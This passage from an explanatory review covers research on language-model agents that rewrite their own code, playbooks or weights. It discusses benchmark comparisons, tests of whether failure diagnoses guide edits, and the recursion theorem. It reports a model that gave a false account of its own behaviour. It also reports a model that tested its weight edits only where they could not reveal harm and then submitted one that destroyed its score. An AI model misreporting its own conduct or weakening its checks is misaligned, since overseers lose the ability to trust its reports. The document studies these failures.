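| Huxley method, as run by Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 64.0% |
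| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 93.3% |

Before any self-modification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did with o3-mini. The Mendel result stands out because the gain itself is so large. An independent run with held-out problems would be more useful than raising the score by another few points.

The problems also differ. Darzi and colleagues scored agents on 145 Polyglot problems that the search had not used, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's full score includes the problems it trained on. On Polyglot's public leaderboard, an agent can see the test results once and try again, which Zhang and colleagues did not allow.

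SWE-bench scores have the same trouble. SICA's 53% comes from a random subset and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% from a staged subset of up to 200 problems. The Huxley machine's 56.7% and the Mendel machine's 78.3% come from sets of 60, with different models. On 60 problems, a system with a true success rate of 55% will often score from 43% to 67% by chance. SWE-bench is also so widely used that its problems are probably in the models' training data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. A fair comparison would give every system the same model, starting scaffold and budget, and score the results on problems that none of them had used to choose an agent.

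## Do self-rewriting language-model agents use knowledge of themselves?

A benchmark score at the end of a run can't show whether a self-rewriting agent improved by using knowledge of itself. A round of the Darwin Gödel Machine begins with a model diagnosing one of the agent's failures and proposing an improvement, so the system appears to use a self-model to decide how to change. But a system that made sensible edits without looking at any failures, tested them all and built on the best would also improve. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this kind of process "blind variation and selective retention" in 1960.

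### Does an edit repair the failure that prompted it?

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found a way to separate the two explanations using records of past runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine normally picks one of the parent's failures at random to diagnose, so the child should repair that failure more often than the others only if the diagnosis guides the edit. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

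He measures three things about each edit. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 60 problems, and the diagnosing model sees one of the 20. The child solves that one and 3 of the other 19, but fails 5 problems that its parent had solved.

- *Directedness* compares the failure shown with the other failures. Here it is 100% against 16%, or 84 points.
- *Category-level spread* compares other failures of the same kind with the rest. If the child repairs 2 of 5 in the same programming language and 1 of 14 in other languages, the spread is 40% against 7%, or 33 points.
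- *Net score change* is repairs minus breakages. Here it is 4 minus 5 out of 60, a fall of 1.7 points.

So an edit can repair the failure it targets and still make the agent worse. It can also repair that failure by luck. This child repaired 4 of 20 failures, so an unguided edit with the same number of repairs would have had a 4 in 20 chance of repairing the one shown. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of targeted failures we should expect to be repaired without guidance.

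The public logs cover three versions of the system, each run on SWE-bench and Polyglot: the full system, one in which the first agent makes all the edits, and one that always edits the latest working agent. They contain 145 edits that were prompted by a particular failure and produced a working child that attempted the same problem. The children fixed 12 of the failures that prompted the edits, while 16.4 would be expected by chance. They fixed 8.3% of these failures and 11.6% of the others, a difference of −3.3 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). In the full system's SWE-bench run, which produced the well-known rise from 20% to 50%, none of the 23 edits fixed the failure that prompted it.

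Earlier edits affect which failures are available later, so He's main test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and repeatedly stakes part of it on the failure shown doing better than chance. If the diagnoses have no effect, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The gambler finished with 0.15, which is no evidence of an effect. The edits also showed no detectable tendency to repair other problems in the same language or software project.

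The test would have had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. It could also miss general improvements. The system tells the diagnosing model to propose something general, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Three different failures in two projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of a whole file. Such a change may help equally with every problem, in which case its directedness is zero. The diagnosis might therefore have correctly identified something about the agent, such as its lack of a good editing tool, without He's measure detecting it.

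### What selection can do alone

If the diagnoses usually gave good general advice, the average edit should have raised the score. On SWE-bench, the average edit in the full system raised the score by 1.1 points. The standard deviation over 39 edits was 7.2 points, so the true average could be zero. Out of 58 problems, a typical edit led the agent to solve about 7 it had failed before and to fail about 6 it had solved.

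He then simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times using edits with an average effect of zero. In the first two versions, individual edits still helped or harmed by around 6 points. In the third they had no real effect, only measurement noise. The simulations used the system's own rules for choosing parents:

| Version | Best score observed | Median best score in simulations | Range of the middle 90% |
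|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Unaimed edits and a good test are therefore enough to produce scores like these. They may not explain the actual scores, though, because He estimated the size of the variation from the same runs, and the ranges are wide enough that edits with a modest average benefit might fit just as well. The result agrees with earlier work by Melcer and colleagues, who found that automatic prompt improvement worked about as well when the feedback was deliberately wrong.

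"Blind" here means only that knowledge of the particular failure made no detectable contribution. Every edit still draws on the language model's extensive general knowledge of programming. Changing random characters in a program would almost always break it, but 49% of the full system's attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent.

Agents did have one advantage when they edited themselves. When the first agent edited all its descendants, the share of attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. When agents edited themselves, it rose from 43% to 55%. This could mean that an agent is better at editing the code it runs on, but a simpler explanation is that later agents had better file editors and used them to edit themselves. Comparing how well a late agent edits its own code and unfamiliar code would help to settle this.

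### When an agent sees its own mistake

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, information about a failure reaches the code only through a general proposal. Other experiments used a more direct route. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short set of instructions called a playbook. The same model then received one question it had failed, its own response and the correct answer, and wrote a diagnosis and a new playbook.

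This time, the rewrites of a sound playbook did target the question shown. Of 27 rewrites, 14 repaired that question, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The repair rate was 24.5 points higher than for other failures, with an interval from 6.5 to 42.6. But the rewrites lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, and only 4 raised it. Eighteen of the 27 had changed the line that told the model to keep its reasoning short and to format its answer in a particular way. More lenient scoring removed about half the loss.

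He also planted faulty rules in the playbook, so that many failures shared a cause that an edit could remove. Rewrites then raised the score by an average of 5.4 points (interval 3.2 to 7.7).

One planted rule was to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. In 5 of 6 cases, the diagnosis blamed the rounding, and the new playbook restricted the rule and repaired the failure. Another rule was to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". In 6 of 12 cases, the diagnosis stated that the model had failed to follow this rule, although it had followed it exactly. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem, and two made the rule firmer. The model had an accurate record of its answer in front of it but produced a false account of its own behaviour. (The numbers are small, and one coder classified the diagnoses. The paper is inconsistent about whether that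 was He or an AI assistant.)

A larger study, with an analysis plan written in advance, varied the feedback while keeping the target the same. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20.0 percentage points more often when the feedback showed that failure rather than a similar one (interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, also a small model, the difference was 6.7 points and could be zero.

Knowing which part to change seems to have mattered more. In an experiment by He, an agent answered questions about a shop's records by writing programs that called five helper functions. One version of the agent had bugs in three of them. Across the sound and faulty versions, rewriting everything raised accuracy on new questions by 4.4 points, while editing only the part at fault raised it by 11.2. This fits EURISKO's record of successful edits to well-described parts. However, the experiment's software found the faulty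 helper by substituting the correct version of each one, which an agent repairing itself couldn't do.

Agents can sometimes find the right part to edit. When Qwen3-4B chose which section of its playbook to change, it gained 2.7 points more than when the software picked at random from all sections except the most relevant one. Phi-4-mini showed no clear benefit from choosing. Even Qwen3-4B's advantage disappeared over eight rounds of editing and testing. When the playbook contained the faulty rounding rule, rewriting all of it gained 14.5 points and editing chosen sections gained 13.3, because both methods eventually removed the rule. With a sound playbook, neither method gained as much as one point. If an agent gets several attempts, a test that rejects bad edits can make up for choosing the wrong section.

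### Kleene's theorem and the introspection threshold

He's agents worked with fragments of a self-model, such as a page of instructions or a few functions. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that lasting self-improvement needs much more. They start from John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s on machines that build machines. Von Neumann thought that below a certain level of complexity, a machine could build only simpler machines, while above it a machine could build its equal or better. They conjecture that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system reaches when it can simulate its own operation and use the results to direct its changes.

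Self-reference, defined broadly, means that a system contains a description of its own structure, state or rules. The mathematics comes from Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938. The theorem states that for any procedure *f* that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*). A programmer can therefore write a program as if it already had its own text to work on.

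For example, let *f* take a program and return one that prints the original's length. The theorem then guarantees that some program prints its own length. Here is one in Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))
```

The program is 41 characters long and prints 41. It rebuilds its own text the same way the Lisp program that prints itself does.

For introspection, suppose *f* takes a program and returns one that simulates it for at most *T* steps. By the theorem, there is then a program that simulates itself for at most *T* steps. Without the limit, the simulation might run forever. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add a function that scores the simulated run and another that edits the program in response. The program then tests itself and produces a changed version, which does the same.

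A program that simulates itself can reproduce only a small part of its own run. If simulating one step takes ten real steps, then 10,000 real steps cover only the first 1,000 steps of the run, and the simulated copy may spend most of those simulating itself. The theorem gives a program access to its own text, but it doesn't help the program choose what to change, because it holds for any scoring and editing functions that always finish, including very bad ones.

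Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report proofs that, in this formal model, a program of the right form can become any other program through a finite series of edits. They also report proofs that a self-contained program with complete power to direct its own modification must contain a description of its whole body and something that can read it, and that no general method can decide whether an edit is an improvement. They report that, with suitable scoring and editing functions, their design is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits its optimality guarantee. That guarantee depends on finding a proof for each rewrite, so the equivalence doesn't remove the main obstacle to building a Gödel machine.

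Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's claim that real AI systems face such a threshold is still a conjecture, which they support by reviewing other people's experiments. The results of those experiments are mixed. Binder and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. In the same year, Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no sign, in the models' judgements about language, of knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacked. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that current models have only partial and unreliable "quasi-introspection".

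The conjecture concerns improvement that continues without outside help. It doesn't imply that every useful edit needs a complete self-description, and He's agents removed the rounding rule without one. Both He's agents and the Darwin Gödel Machine's depended on tests that people had supplied.

### A model that edited its own weights

According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, nobody has established that deployed language models can inspect and control their own weights. A model's weights are far too numerous to fit into its input, so Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model tools to analyse and overwrite its weights.

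Earlier systems changed weights less directly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training data and instructions for using it, and ordinary training then changed the weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also let the model design the templates for its data. Its best version came close to the strongest human-designed template but did not beat it. The closest precedent is a blog post of 2 November 2026 by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT. As The Rio Times describes it, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a separate small model and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

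Fan and colleagues used Qwen3.5 27B, a language model with 27 billion weights. On many mathematics problems, it reached a limit of 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) before finishing its answer, sometimes after repeating one sentence hundreds of times. Nearly all the answers it finished were right.

Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model could run up to 200 pieces of code on its weights, but the software blocked ordinary training. The model could also request up to 20 runs of itself, for example to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems. In the main series of sessions, the software then tested the chosen edit once on 256 reserved problems and showed the model the result. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

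The original weights scored 57.2% on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. These are the eight sessions:

| Session | Edit | Decision | Score | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing value by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | 57.8% | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Subtracted a measured pattern of activity in layer 63 | Submitted | 61.3% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
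| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Withdrew | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed decay rates in 1 and 9 layers | Withdrew after the check | – | – |
| 8 | Raised the same timing value by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | 63.8% | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

In two sessions under an earlier version of these rules, the model submitted no edit. In another session, without the reserved check, it submitted an edit that raised the score from 57.2% to 58.3%.

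Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three different scores would also appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

The two best edits differ in how much they relied on a self-model. In session 2, the model compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers and edited along the difference. The session 8 edit, which gained more, made the same small change in every layer of one type. A search through a short list of uniform changes might also have found it, relying mostly on the tests. Fan and colleagues report no comparison with random or uniform edits chosen by the same tests. The session 8 edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, which could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

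Three smaller models from the same family failed. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Its code failed nine times in ten, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights" to edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, and the edited version solved no problems in any of 17 tests. It kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so the tests could not reveal whether an edit had made it worse. It then submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

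Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but they report only one complete session for each smaller model working on its own weights. In its only session with the same token limit, the 27-billion-parameter model also found nothing worth submitting. The failures show that large random changes are useless. A fairer test would compare self-knowledge with a method that lacks it but makes small, systematic changes and follows the test results.

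The best evidence that accurate information helps comes from a repair task. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced the copy's score to zero. They gave the copy to the undamaged model, which was told only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical weight and found the damaged matrix, where the ratio was 1,397, against at most 162 elsewhere. But it wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and limited extreme values in 19 other matrices as well.

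| Version of the copy | Score on 200 new problems |
|---|---|
| Damaged | 0% |
| With the model's changes to the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% |
| With the model's full repair | 33.0% |
| With its change to the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Before the damage | 58.5% |

Finding the right matrix made the repair possible, and the mistaken belief about the others led to a loss of 22 points. Blind variation would have been unlikely to choose that matrix so quickly. But any capable program could compute the ratio, a simple statistic, for any network, as GPT-6 Astra's edits to another model also suggest. To show that *self*-knowledge helped, Fan and colleagues would have had to give the same task to a different model of similar ability.

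The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the preprint by 26 November.

### Models that help build later models

Laboratories also use existing models to develop new ones, and people often call this self-improvement too. The model may write code, run experiments or prepare data, while the laboratory trains a separate successor and decides whether to release it. The weights and code of the model that did the work can stay unchanged, and the model needs a good description of the project but not of itself.
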